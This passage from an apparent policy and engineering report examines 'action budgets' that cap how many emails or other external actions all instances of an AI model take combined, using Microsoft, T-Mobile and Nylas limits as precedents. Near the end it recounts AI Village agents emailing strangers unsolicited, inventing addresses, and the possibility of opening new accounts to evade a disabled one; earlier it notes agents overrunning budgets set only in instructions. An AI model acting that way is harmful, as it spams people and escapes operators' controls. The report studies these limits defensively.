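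Many platforms limit actions through their terms of service, as T-Mobile does with texts per tax number. Loosemore recommends controls on the action itself, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer, because they work even when the service can't tell that software is acting. But a platform's limit usually applies to an account or a company, so a model with 500 operators has 500 allowances on every platform.

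Platforms could go further and admit only agents with approved identifiers. Chan and colleagues warn that users might then have to choose agents from a few certified companies, which might serve them poorly or log far too much about them. They suggest requiring approved identifiers only for high-risk services. It would be more sensible to start an action budget with bulk email and payments than with every website.

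Legislators could compel the parties to share totals, as US trading rules already do for large traders who use several brokers. A law might require developers to report daily counts and platforms to provide samples for comparison. Such reporting seems a better first step than a fixed limit, because no one yet knows what totals are normal.

### Current commitments and laws

The main commitments and laws of late 2026 cover how capable a model is, how its developer tests it, and who may stop it, but not how many actions its instances may take in total. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes evidence-based safety arguments, reviews before each wider release, and a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The halt system shows that central control over running models is practical, but stopping a job is different from letting it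 continue up to a set number of actions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, guides how the model should act rather than limiting its number of actions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of these measures limits actions, but the standards could include a limit and the auditors could check compliance with it.

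In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that identifiers could form part of that duty. But someone told only that a message comes from an AI can't tell which model sent it or how many others it sent that day. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold takes no account of what the model's instances do afterwards. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models and restrict their sale, so it could conceivably press a developer to adopt an action budget, but the Act sets no figure for one.

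In early December 2026, the US Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though this is different from limiting how many actions models take. Its liability rule may be more relevant, because making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties would give them a financial reason to find out how many actions their models take.

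## How can one limit be kept and shared among thousands of instances?

A developer can hold thousands of instances to one limit by checking every email, payment or release against a shared counter before allowing it. Big internet companies often avoid this design because it slows web traffic. Agents' external actions are much rarer than web requests, so the delay matters less. Sharing the limit fairly is harder, because one busy customer can use it up before the others start work.

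The examples below again use a budget of 20,000 emails a day for all instances of a model combined. The agents send their emails through 200 gateways, which are servers that can allow or refuse an action.

### Token buckets and sliding windows

A common way to limit a rate is the token bucket. The tokens here are permissions to act, not tokens of text. The bucket has a capacity and a refill rate, and each action uses one token. Suppose a bucket holds up to 10 tokens and gains 2 a minute. When it is full, agents can send 10 emails at once, but the eleventh has to wait 30 seconds. If they then send nothing for three minutes, they have 6 tokens. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that the company's API uses this method, and that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

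If a token bucket has a capacity of C and a refill rate of ρ, agents can take at most C + ρW actions in any period of length W. A bucket that holds enough tokens for 20,000 emails and refills at 20,000 a day allows 40,000 emails in 24 hours, because agents can empty it at once and then use each new token as it arrives. A capacity of 2,000 and a refill rate of 750 an hour would limit the 24-hour total to 20,000.

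The sliding window in the definition of an action budget limits the total more directly. Microsoft's email limits also use a sliding window, which lasts 24 hours. The exact version stores the time of every action, which takes a lot of memory and processing when traffic is heavy. Desgats's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* describes a version adopted by Cloudflare that uses less of both. It stores only two numbers, the counts for the current minute and the previous one.

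Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate for those 60 seconds is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5 requests, just under the limit. Cloudflare checked this method on 400 million requests and found that it had wrongly allowed or refused only 0.003% of them.

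The estimate assumes that requests arrived evenly during the previous period, which is unrealistic for agents that may all react to the same trigger. If a fleet sends its 20,000 emails between 11 p.m. and midnight, the estimate falls to 10,000 by noon, and the fleet can send another 10,000, for a total of 30,000 in about 13 hours. The estimate is unnecessary for an action budget, since storing the exact times of 20,000 emails takes only about 160 kilobytes.

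### A central counter

The simplest way to enforce the budget is to keep one counter and have every gateway query it before each action. If the count is below 20,000, the counter adds one and approves the email. Otherwise it rejects the email.

Checking the count and adding to it have to happen as a single step. Otherwise, two gateways can both read 19,999, both send an email and both record a total of 20,000, although 20,001 emails have gone out. Khan (2026) tested this mistake in *Token Budgets*, with several agents spending from one budget. A shared counter without a lock overshot in all 30 runs, while a properly locked one never did in 30. The budget covered money spent on running models, but the same error would affect a count of emails.

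Central limits already work for at least one kind of external action. Let's Encrypt (2025) issues free certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the right website, and limits how many each registered domain can get per week. It keeps the counts in Redis, a fast database that works mainly in memory, and says the system can handle over a billion active certificates. However, each limit applies to a single domain, not to the total that Let's Encrypt issues.

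Desgats rejected a central counter for Cloudflare, whose servers are spread around the world, because every web request would have had to wait for a distant machine, and a fault in that machine would have affected all of them. The delay matters less for an action budget, since an agent that has spent several seconds writing an email can wait a fraction of a second longer to send it. The counter would also have few requests to handle, as 20,000 emails a day averages one every 4.3 seconds, and a million a day is about 12 a second. However, a central counter can still fail, and that would affect every instance that depends on it.

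### Fixed shares

The developer can divide the budget among the gateways in advance, so that they don't have to check a shared counter before each action. If the limit is 20,000 emails a day and there are 200 gateways, each gateway gets 100. The total can't exceed 20,000 as long as each gateway stays within its share, even if the gateways lose contact with one another.

The drawback is that demand is rarely even. A gateway with an allowance of 100 emails has to refuse the 101st, although the other 199 gateways may have sent nothing. *Amazon DynamoDB* (Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in Amazon's database service, which split each customer's allowance equally among the sections of a table. A table with 3,200 units of write capacity, for instance, had four sections with 800 units each. When most of the traffic went to one section, the service sometimes rejected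 requests even though the customer's total allowance was sufficient. Amazon later built a service that tracks use across the whole table, according to uvdn7's *Notes on Amazon's DynamoDB USENIX ATC'22 Paper*.

Gateways could instead draw small blocks from the central budget, say 20 emails at a time, and request more when they run out. This wastes less, but if a gateway crashes, the unused part of its block may be lost. ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks* says that engineers at the data company Databricks considered and rejected a similar scheme, partly because of awkward cases when a block expires or runs out.

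Shares are also useful when one agent starts others. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes that the budgets an agent gives its helpers can't add up to more than its own. An agent with 100 emails left could give 40 to one helper and 60 to another, but couldn't give 100 to each. Without such a rule, agents could increase the total by delegating. Khan collected 110 reports about missing or broken spending limits in agent software, 63 of them confirmed overruns, and classed 11 of the 110 as problems with delegation to several agents. Khan chose the projects partly because they had such problems, so the reports don't show how common the fault is.

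### Local counts reconciled later

A third design lets each gateway act on its own copy of the total and report its actions afterwards. Databricks chose this for its internal traffic. According to ByteByteGo, Databricks' machines allow requests by default and report their counts about every 100 milliseconds. No request has to wait, but the gateways can exceed the limit before their copies of the total show that it has been reached.

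The worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose that G gateways each let through r actions a second, using a total that is s seconds old. When the true total reaches the limit, every gateway may carry on for another s seconds, so the excess can be as large as

G × r × s

If 200 gateways each send 50 emails a second and the delay is 2 seconds, they could exceed the limit by up to 20,000 emails, bringing the total to twice the daily budget. A delay of 100 milliseconds would reduce the maximum excess to 1,000 emails.

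If the agents sent 20,000 emails a day at a steady rate, they would send less than one every two seconds, and an out-of-date count would hardly matter. The excess is large only in a burst, but bursts are one of the main reasons to have a budget. The developer can reduce the excess by also capping how fast each gateway sends. With a cap of one email a second per gateway, the excess is at most 400, so an internal limit of 19,600 would keep the true total within 20,000. This works only while the reports keep arriving. A gateway that can send 50 emails a second could send 180,000 if it lost contact for an hour.

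This design works even less well for rare, serious actions. If the budget is ten signed contracts a day, 200 gateways could approve 200 contracts in the same second, because each gateway's count would still be zero.

Several companies that sell gateways for AI models or other software warn customers that usage can exceed a limit. Databricks' *Apply rate limits to model and MCP services* says the system records usage only after it sends a response, so requests that arrive together "can all go through before usage is counted". Separate copies of the service enforce limits independently. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* also warns about bursts of simultaneous requests. Microsoft's *Advanced request throttling with Azure API Management* says rate limiting is "never completely accurate". Each region has its own counter for rate limits, so a customer who sets a limit of 100 requests a minute and uses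 three regions may get 300. Microsoft's longer-term quotas use one counter for all regions.

These companies have good reasons to accept some error. Their limits mostly protect servers and control costs, and a server can recover from a brief burst if traffic slows afterwards. Databricks says that the average rate settles at the limit over time. That isn't enough for an action budget, because refusing tomorrow's emails doesn't recall the extra ones sent today. A central counter is therefore better for most external actions, and certainly for irreversible ones.

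### Reservations

Some actions take time to complete. An agent may prepare an order, wait an hour for an employee to approve it, and then place it or give up. If the counter adds the order only at the end, a hundred agents could all prepare orders when the limit allows only one more. If it adds the order at the start and never subtracts it when the agent gives up, abandoned orders use up the limit.

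A reservation avoids both problems. O'Neil developed the idea in *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986) for databases that many people change at once, such as a warehouse's stock record. Earlier systems often locked the record until one user had finished. O'Neil's method sets aside only the quantity that user might need, so others can keep using the rest.

In O'Neil's example, a warehouse has 100 items. One user reserves 50, so only 50 are certain to remain. A second user asks for 50 on the condition that at least 20 remain. The system refuses, because nothing would be left if both went ahead. The second user then reserves 20 on the condition that at least 30 remain, and the system accepts. When the first user asks for 20 more, the system refuses, because that could leave only 10 and break the promise to the second user. Later the first user takes the 50 items and the second cancels, which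 returns 20 to the stock.

An action budget could work in the same way:

1. The gateway asks to reserve one or more units.
2. The counter adds up the actions already taken, the units other agents have reserved and the new request. It agrees only if the sum is within the budget.
3. If the action goes ahead, the gateway confirms it and the counter moves the units from "reserved" to "used".
4. If the agent gives up, the gateway cancels the reservation and the units become available again.

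Suppose agents have sent 19,400 emails and reserved another 500. The counter can accept a request for 100 more, but not for 200, because agents might send all the reserved emails.

Each reservation needs a unique identifier, just as a retried action does. Without one, if the counter's reply is lost and the gateway asks again, it would reserve a second unit for the same email. O'Neil's records include a transaction number for this kind of bookkeeping. *Design a Distributed Rate Limiter*, an online engineering guide, suggests storing each decision under an idempotency key for a day, so that a retry receives the original answer. The gateway should create the key itself and tie it to the content of the action, so that an agent can't use one approved key for many different emails.

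A reservation also needs a time limit, because an agent may crash without cancelling it. But an action can go through late, as the duplicated LinkedIn post did. If the gateway has already tried to send the email and doesn't know the result, it is safer to count the unit as used until the mail server confirms that the email wasn't sent.

Reservations hold capacity that may go unused when nobody knows how much an agent will need. Khan's software had to estimate the cost of each call to a model before making it, and its standard method reserved about four to six times the actual cost. A single email doesn't have this problem because it needs exactly one unit per recipient. A script that might contact between 10 and 1,000 people would have to reserve 1,000 units at the start or request more as it runs.

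### When the counter can't be reached

If the central counter breaks down, the gateways can either stop all actions ("failing closed") or let them all through ("failing open"). Failing closed could delay fraud warnings and medical reminders. Failing open removes the limit until the counter is working again, which gives an attacker a reason to disable it.

Commercial systems tend to favour keeping the service running. Unkey's *Rate limiting* describes a product in which normal requests don't have to wait for a global counter. According to the online handbook *Rate Limiting*, the payments company Stripe lets requests through when its counter fails, which happens for 0.01% of requests. Such failures usually happen close together, and a fleet could exceed its daily budget many times over during an hour without a counter. If the failures were spread evenly, only about 2 emails in 20,000 would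 go uncounted.

As a compromise, the developer could set the central limit at 18,000 and give each of the 200 gateways a fixed allowance of 10 emails to use only when it can't reach the counter. The total would still be at most 20,000. Ten emails per gateway wouldn't last long in a serious outage, so the developer would have to decide which emails to prioritize. For actions that are hard to reverse, such as signing contracts, it would usually be better to stop during an outage.

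### Telling agents about the limit

A developer could also write the limit into the model's instructions and rely on the agents to follow it. Instructions alone can't enforce a shared limit, even if every agent always obeys them. If one of 1,000 agents has sent 15 emails, its own count doesn't show whether the other 999 have sent 200 in total or 19,985. The agent would need a running total from outside, and that total could be out of date by the time the agent acts.

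Ye and Tan distinguish "soft" enforcement, in which software shows an agent how much of its budget is left, from "hard" enforcement, in which an outside monitor stops the agent. They warn that agents may exceed budgets that exist only in their instructions. In one of their 50 trials of a three-agent research team, an agent with a budget of 40,000 text tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor acted late because the number of tokens is known only after a call to the model finishes. A counter for emails can avoid this delay by checking the number of recipients before an email leaves the system.

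Telling agents about a limit can still change how they work. In another experiment, Ye and Tan gave pairs of agents 70 programming problems, once with limits and regular updates on the remaining budget and once without the updates. The limited agents used 90% fewer tokens and solved 53% of the problems instead of 60%, a difference of five problems that could be due to chance. But they could make at most three attempts and the others six, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in tokens came from the updates.

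Agents are also poor at judging how much they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. They first let each model work without a budget, then replayed its work step by step and asked it to estimate how much more it would use. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

On the software repairs, the best model's range contained the right answer 44% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7's did 30% of the time. The warehouse setting is the closest to an action budget, because the agent's orders used up money, time and storage space. Even there, the best model was right only about half the time. In every setting, all five models underestimated their needs more often than they overestimated them. After using 60% of the budget on a task that was going to fail, they still called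 it feasible more than 70% of the time.

The results come from models that newer ones have since replaced, and they measure how well the models estimate, not whether they obey a limit. Training helped a small model mostly with the simpler question of whether a puzzle was feasible, where its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, the ranges it estimated contained the right answer only 47% of the time. What it learned on one task also carried over poorly to others.

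Agents that underestimate how many actions a job needs will reach the limit partway through it. An agent that has to email 300 customers about a product recall should therefore reserve all 300 emails before it starts. Agents' judgment can still help avoid waste. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping whenever a model declared its task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

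### Sharing the budget

The simplest rule for sharing is first come, first served. If 500 operators share the 20,000 emails, a company that starts sending a newsletter at midnight, at 50 emails a second, will use them all in under seven minutes. With a 24-hour sliding window, the other 499 operators can't send anything until the next midnight. A clinic that has never sent more than 30 emails a day might be unable to send its appointment reminders.

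Commercial systems have the same weakness. Microsoft warns that a single user can use up an entire quota and prevent a developer's other customers from using the application. Databricks lets customers set one maximum for a whole service, and the system blocks all requests when traffic exceeds it, regardless of individual users' limits.

Like per-agent limits, separate limits for each user don't cap the total. Airbnb found that thousands of callers requesting the same popular listing could overload part of its database while each stayed within its quota. Cloudflare's spending limits let an operator set one budget for all its agents or give each agent the full budget separately.

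A developer would need both kinds of limit. Anthropic already combines them for requests to its models. In its example, an organisation that can use 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one of its workspaces to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. The organisation's limit still applies even if the workspace limits add up to more. Some of Anthropic's limits also cover several versions of a model together, so a customer can't get a second allowance by switching from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. But none of these limits covers more than one organisation, and Anthropic describes them as maximums, "not guaranteed minimums".

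If no operator could send more than 2,000 emails a day, it would take ten operators instead of one to exhaust the budget of 20,000. The clinic would still have no guarantee unless the developer reserved capacity that nobody else could use. For example, the developer could reserve 20 emails a day for each of the 500 operators, 10,000 in total, and leave the other 10,000 in a common pool. The clinic could then always send 20 reminders a day and would need only 10 more from the pool.

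The drawback is idle capacity. If 400 of the operators send nothing, 8,000 emails go unused while the newsletter company waits. Unused emails are harder to lend than computing power, which a borrower can return in a moment. A sent email stays in the count for 24 hours, so an operator that lends its 20 emails in the morning can't get them back that afternoon.

Equal shares also suit some operators much better than others. Ye and Tan suggest dividing a budget equally when needs are unknown, in proportion to expected work when they are known, or by negotiation, with a cap to discourage excessive claims. They hold back 10–15% for unexpected needs and reclaim what finished agents didn't use. These methods work well for a team of agents with one owner, but competing businesses have more reason to exaggerate their needs, and shares based on past use would favour the operators that already use the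 most. Mohammadi's purchasing simulation, discussed later, gives some evidence on fair shares.

Urgent messages could have their own reserve within the total, say 1,000 emails for fraud warnings and safety recalls. Anthropic's API has separate token limits for its Priority Tier, so setting up a reserve isn't technically difficult. Deciding what counts as urgent is harder, because every operator would want its own messages to qualify. The developer could approve particular uses in advance and check a sample of the emails afterwards.

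When the budget runs out, the software has to give agents further instructions. Anthropic's API often returns the number of seconds to wait before retrying, and an action counter could do the same, as long as it doesn't make thousands of agents retry at the same moment. Cloudflare lets customers switch to a cheaper model when their spending limit runs out. That makes sense for controlling costs, but it would defeat an action budget, because the second model would send the remaining emails.

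## What have limits on email and text messages shown?

Microsoft and T-Mobile limit how many messages a whole organisation can send in a day, however many people or programs send them. Their experience suggests that a shared limit can work on a very large scale and can disrupt ordinary business less than a limit on each sender. It also shows that a shared limit's effectiveness depends heavily on who shares it, because a sender that can easily split into two gets a separate limit for each part.

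### Microsoft's limit on a whole organisation

Exchange Online is Microsoft's email service for businesses. Until 2025 it relied mostly on a limit of 10,000 recipients a day for each mailbox, which works like a per-agent limit. An organisation with 1,000 mailboxes could therefore reach 10 million recipients a day. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) announced an additional limit on the total sent by everyone in a customer account, which Microsoft calls a tenant.

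The limit depends on L, the number of email licences the organisation has bought:

daily limit = 500 × L^0.7 + 9,500

An organisation with one licence can email 10,000 external recipients a day. The limit rises to 72,446 with 1,000 licences and 1,590,639 with 100,000. Because the exponent is less than 1, each extra licence adds less than the one before. The daily limit per licence falls from 10,000 recipients for the smallest of these organisations to about 16 for the largest. Unused licences also count, so an organisation can raise its limit by buying more licences than it needs.

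Microsoft had to settle many of the questions about units that an action budget would raise. It counts one unit for each external recipient of each message. A thousand messages to the same customer count as 1,000 units. One message to a mailing list with 1,000 external addresses also counts as 1,000, because Microsoft expands the list, and any lists inside it, before counting. Expanding lists removes most of the weakness of counting recipients, although a list hosted by another organisation presumably still counts as one address.

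Automatic replies, delivery receipts and notifications from Microsoft's other products don't count toward the limit. An AI agent that answers customers' questions does a similar job to an automatic reply, but its answers would count if they went out as ordinary email.

Some companies send their outgoing mail through another service, for example to add a signature, before it returns to Exchange Online for delivery. Microsoft used to count these emails more than once because it counted emails each time they passed a checkpoint. If each email counted twice, a business with a limit of 10,000 could reach only 5,000 people. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it had fixed the problem.

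The limit uses a 24-hour sliding window, and emails that exceed it bounce with a message that gives the reason.

Microsoft introduced the limit slowly. Before blocking any emails, it gave each organisation a report showing its daily count and what the limit would have blocked. Blocking began in April 2025 for organisations with up to 25 licences. It reached those with more than 500 in March 2026, ten months later than Microsoft had first planned, and the largest in late April. A developer could introduce an action budget in the same way.

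Microsoft said its usage data showed that the limit wouldn't affect most customers. It gave no figures on how much spam the limit stops, so the case is much better evidence that a shared limit is practical than that it reduces abuse.

### The incentive to split

Microsoft's formula does not limit the number of accounts. One business can hold several, and Microsoft treats email between them as external. If an organisation with 100,000 licences split them among 100 accounts of 1,000 each, its combined limit would rise about 4.6 times, from 1,590,639 recipients a day to 7,244,600.

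In general, dividing L licences equally among k accounts gives a combined limit of

k × (500 × (L/k)^0.7 + 9,500) = 500 × k^0.3 × L^0.7 + 9,500 × k

Both terms grow with k. The first grows because small accounts get more recipients per licence, and the second because every account gets the flat 9,500. With 100 accounts, the first term is about four times as large as with one, and the second is 100 times as large. Accounts with one licence get the most recipients per licence, and 160 of them could reach 1.6 million people a day, slightly more than a single account with 100,000 licences.

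Microsoft could remove the incentive by allowing the same number of recipients for every licence. But at 16 per licence, the rate for the largest organisation in the example, a plumber with one licence could email only 16 people a day, while at 10,000 per licence the largest organisation could email a billion. Any formula that allows small customers more per licence than large ones gives a large customer a reason to pose as several small ones.

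In autumn 2026 Microsoft made it slower to split email across new accounts. According to *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), a new account gets 10% of its normal limit until it is 31 days old, then 25% until the end of day 60. The table shows the effect on 100 new accounts with 1,000 licences each.

| Age of the accounts | Daily limit for each | Combined daily limit | Share of one established account's limit (100,000 licences) |
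|---|---|---|---|
| Under 31 days | about 7,245 | 724,460 | 46% |
| 31–60 days | about 18,112 | 1,811,150 | 114% |
| Over 60 days | 72,446 | 7,244,600 | 455% |

Splitting therefore reduces sending capacity in the first month, leaves it about the same in the second and brings the full gain from the third. If every account sent its daily maximum, the 100 new accounts would together have sent more than the established one by around day 64, which is a short wait for an organisation that plans ahead.

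The change probably does more against spammers, who tend to lose their accounts quickly. Microsoft (2025) reported that spammers often use newly created accounts to send bursts of spam before the company can intervene. A new account with one licence can now reach only 1,000 people a day in its first month. Microsoft also cut the limit for trial accounts from 5,000 recipients a day to 500, and it allows only 100 a day from the free web domain that comes with each account, so a spammer has to set up a custom domain to send more. Microsoft can also add further restrictions when an account behaves suspiciously.

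A separate formula for schools with free licences now raises the number of free licences to the power 0.3 instead of 0.7. As a result, 10,000 free licences add about 7,900 recipients a day, compared with about 315,000 for 10,000 paid ones. It seems right for any shared limit to increase only a little for things that cost little to acquire.

Splitting would do less damage under an action budget for a whole model, because the total would be fixed. If the developer guaranteed every operator 20 emails a day out of 20,000, a company that registered as 100 operators would have 2,000 guaranteed emails instead of 20, but the model's agents still couldn't send more than 20,000 in total. Other operators would lose part of their share, which would be unfair to them but wouldn't expose the public to more email.

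### The mailbox limit that Microsoft cancelled

Microsoft also tried to tighten the limit on individual mailboxes. Microsoft's *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024) proposed a maximum of 2,000 external recipients a day for each mailbox, within the existing limit of 10,000 recipients. The company planned to introduce the limit in January 2025 but postponed it to 2026. Microsoft's *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) announced on January 6 that the company was dropping the plan indefinitely, after customers complained that the limit would disrupt their work.

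The complaints came even though few mailboxes would have reached the limit. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* explains that some of those mailboxes sent important messages that businesses had built into their routines. Microsoft's alternative was a paid bulk email service with a complicated technical setup, whereas customers had been able to write a message in Outlook and send it to a list.

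One reader of that article described an organisation that sends renewal notices to about 38,000 companies once a year, over five days. A single mailbox limited to 2,000 a day would have needed 19 days. Another reader, who had worked in local government, said that bulk email services expect recipients to have signed up and to be able to unsubscribe, which doesn't suit notices that residents are required to receive.

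A few blog comments are weak evidence of how common such cases are, but Microsoft withdrew the plan even though it had usage data for the whole service. Data on how many senders would reach a limit doesn't show how badly the limit would affect them. A developer considering an action budget should therefore find out which operators have no other way to do the work, and give them a simple way to ask for a larger budget.

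A shared limit can also allow an unusual but harmless sender, such as the business sending renewal notices, while holding a large organisation to a much lower total than a limit on each mailbox would. At 7,600 a day, the notices would fit within Microsoft's organisation-wide limit even for a business with one licence, provided it sent little else that week. The mailbox limit would have blocked them, yet it would have let an organisation with 1,000 mailboxes email 2 million people a day, about 28 times the 72,446 allowed by its organisation-wide limit.

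A limit on each mailbox is still useful because criminals sometimes take over a single mailbox. A business with 10 licences can email 12,006 external recipients a day, and one hijacked mailbox could use 10,000 of those, leaving 2,006 for the other nine. This is another reason to combine an action budget with a limit on each operator or agent, though the limit on each can be fairly loose.

### T-Mobile's limit on business texts

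T-Mobile, one of the main US mobile networks, limits how many texts each business can send to T-Mobile subscribers each day from ordinary ten-digit phone numbers. Businesses usually send these texts through services such as Twilio and Bandwidth. Twilio's *T-Mobile Daily Message Limits for Long Code Messaging with A2P 10DLC* explains that the limit applies to a company's tax number, so every brand, advertising campaign and sending service registered under that number shares one allowance.

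The size of the allowance depends on a trust score, which a company gets through outside vetting.

| Trust score | Daily limit |
|---|---|
| 75–100 | 200,000 |
| 50–74 | 40,000 |
| 25–49 | 10,000 |
| 1–24 | 2,000 |

A company that skips the vetting can send 2,000 segments a day, or 200,000 if it belongs to the Russell 3000, an index of the largest companies on US stock markets. A sole trader can send 1,000. Segments are the pieces into which the network divides a long text, so a clinic limited to 2,000 can send a two-segment reminder to only 1,000 patients. The limit resets at midnight Pacific time instead of using a sliding window.

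Unlike Microsoft with its mailbox limit, T-Mobile lets a company request a higher limit through a special review. According to Bandwidth's *T-Mobile 10DLC*, the review costs $500 per brand and generally takes about two months. Verified government bodies and registered public safety campaigns have no limit. T-Mobile therefore decides in advance which senders are important, instead of judging each text. The wait would be a serious drawback for a business with a sudden need, such as a product recall.

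#### What each sending service can see

A company may not know how close it is to the limit. In Twilio's example, the fictional Owl Company sends texts through its own Twilio account and through a customer-support program called OwlDesk. Both draw on the same allowance. If the limit is 10,000 and Owl Company sends 6,000 texts through Twilio and 3,500 through OwlDesk's provider, it would calculate from Twilio's records that it had used 60% of its allowance, when it had actually used 95%.

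Twilio used to warn customers when they had used 50% or 70% of T-Mobile's daily limit, but it cautioned in *30026* that the warning might be wrong if a customer had several providers. It retired these warnings in May 2026, according to its *T-Mobile A2P 10DLC Daily Limit Warning Error Codes 30025, 30026, and 30027* (2026). Customers can still look up what they have sent through Twilio, and they get an error once the limit blocks a text.

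The limit works anyway because T-Mobile receives all the texts and counts them itself, so the sending services don't have to share totals with one another. An AI developer whose model reaches customers through several cloud companies can't count the model's emails at the receiving end, because they go to many different email providers. T-Mobile's count is also incomplete, since it covers only texts to its own subscribers.

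T-Mobile can count texts by company because each text is linked to a registration. Twilio's *U.S. Carrier Penalties for Non-Compliant Messaging* explains that since September 2023, businesses have had to register before texting US phones from ten-digit numbers, and that unregistered texts don't get through. Websites that support signed requests from AI agents can't count as reliably, because they still let in large amounts of unsigned traffic. Blocking everything unregistered makes the count far more reliable, but it also creates paperwork for honest senders. Twilio has quoted a wait of 10 to 15 days for the review of a new campaign.

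Extra tax numbers are also harder to get than extra email accounts. A company with the top limit of 200,000 would need 100 new, unvetted companies to get another 200,000, while under Microsoft's formula it would need only 20 established one-licence accounts. A company could still abuse the arrangement if its new companies passed the vetting, since each could then have a limit of up to 200,000.

#### Why T-Mobile penalises the use of many numbers

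Using more phone numbers doesn't raise a company's daily limit, but T-Mobile still penalises companies that spread similar texts over many numbers to avoid spam filters. The practice is called snowshoeing, after the way a snowshoe spreads a person's weight.

The filters assess each number partly by its record. If a company sends 50,000 copies of an advertisement from one number, complaints about that number quickly accumulate. If it spreads the copies across 1,000 numbers, each sends only 50 and may never attract enough complaints for the network to mark it as spam. Spreading messages in this way, known as snowshoeing, defeats the filters, which are meant to catch unwanted messages within the total that the daily limit allows.

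Bandwidth lists a $1,000 fee for snowshoeing and a maximum of 49 numbers per campaign, unless the company gets approval for more. A company may have an honest reason to need more, such as giving each of fifty salespeople a number that their customers recognise. Twilio says a company is snowshoeing only if it tries to avoid detection by using more numbers than it needs. Someone therefore has to judge why the company wanted so many numbers, as well as count its texts.

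T-Mobile charges the fine to the sending service, such as Twilio, which passes it on to the customer. If that customer is a software company that sends texts for its own clients, Twilio holds the company responsible for what those clients do. Each company in the chain therefore has a reason to check the next one. An AI developer could similarly hold operators responsible for agents they run on behalf of others.

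### Sending limits for agents' mailboxes

Some companies, including Nylas, now sell mailboxes made for AI agents. According to Nylas' *Agent Account usage limits*, an organisation on the free plan can have three agent accounts at a time. Together they can send 3,000 emails a month, and each can send at most 200 a day. If all three sent 200 a day, they would use up the month's allowance in five days.

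The monthly limit is harder to get around than the daily one. An organisation can delete and recreate accounts as often as it likes, which might reset the daily allowance but not the shared monthly total.

Nylas's paid plan includes a shared allowance of 10,000 emails a month, and Nylas charges for emails beyond that instead of blocking them. The plan has no daily maximum for each account, only a shared limit of five emails a second, or 432,000 a day. Nylas counts messages instead of recipients, and each message can go to 50 people, so in theory one organisation's agents could reach 21.6 million people a day. An operator would need to set its own limit, which Nylas allows for each account.

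Nylas also reserves a unit of the daily allowance before an account sends an email and returns it if the sending fails, as an action budget might. But if an agent that has used up its daily allowance schedules a meeting, the calendar entry appears as normal, while Nylas doesn't send the invitations and gives no warning. The agent would reasonably think that it had invited people. When a limit blocks an action, the software should tell the agent.

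Under separate rules, Nylas pauses an account if 10% of its recent emails go to addresses that don't exist, or if recipients report 0.5% of them as spam. The pause lasts until Nylas staff lift it.

### The AI Village emails

AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage in which agents built on different companies' models pursue a goal together. Each agent has a computer and a Gmail account. On December 22, 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to do as many kind things for people as they could, as a group, by the end of the week. An act counted only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it.

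AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that several agents emailed strangers to thank them for their work, sending hundreds of emails in total. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11, according to the page's AI-written summary, which may contain mistakes. The agents kept careful records of what they had sent, but hardly any recipients replied to say they were pleased.

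On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go. Pike was furious and said so publicly. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the logs of the project that ran the agent. The agent found Pike's address in the record of a change to Go's code, where most readers wouldn't think to look. It spent about six minutes, over several sessions, writing and sending the email, then checked that the number of messages in its "Sent" folder had risen from 58 to 59. Two other well-known programmers who received emails, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, wrote back to object.

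None of the volume limits described above would have stopped these emails. Twenty-four a day is far below the 200 that Nylas allows an agent on its free plan and the 10,000 that Microsoft allows an established business with one licence. If 10,000 agents with the same goal each sent 24 emails a day, they would email 240,000 strangers daily, although each agent would still look moderate by itself. An action budget for the whole model would stop that, but not ten agents sending a few dozen emails each.

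Rules based on recipients' reactions might have caught an earlier case. Willison quotes the organisers' account of two weeks in which Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so presumably well over 10% of the emails bounced, enough for Nylas to pause the accounts. The Christmas emails, by contrast, went to real addresses, and the best-known complaints about them were written replies and a public post, which an automatic count of spam reports would miss.

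The organisers responded by telling the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They soon added a ban on submitting or commenting on code on GitHub, where some of the agents had planned to help instead. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison on Twitter that they should probably have changed the instructions sooner. Willison first thought it would be better to disable the email accounts, but then realised the agents could use their browsers to open new ones elsewhere. A counter on the original accounts would also have missed any emails sent from new ones.

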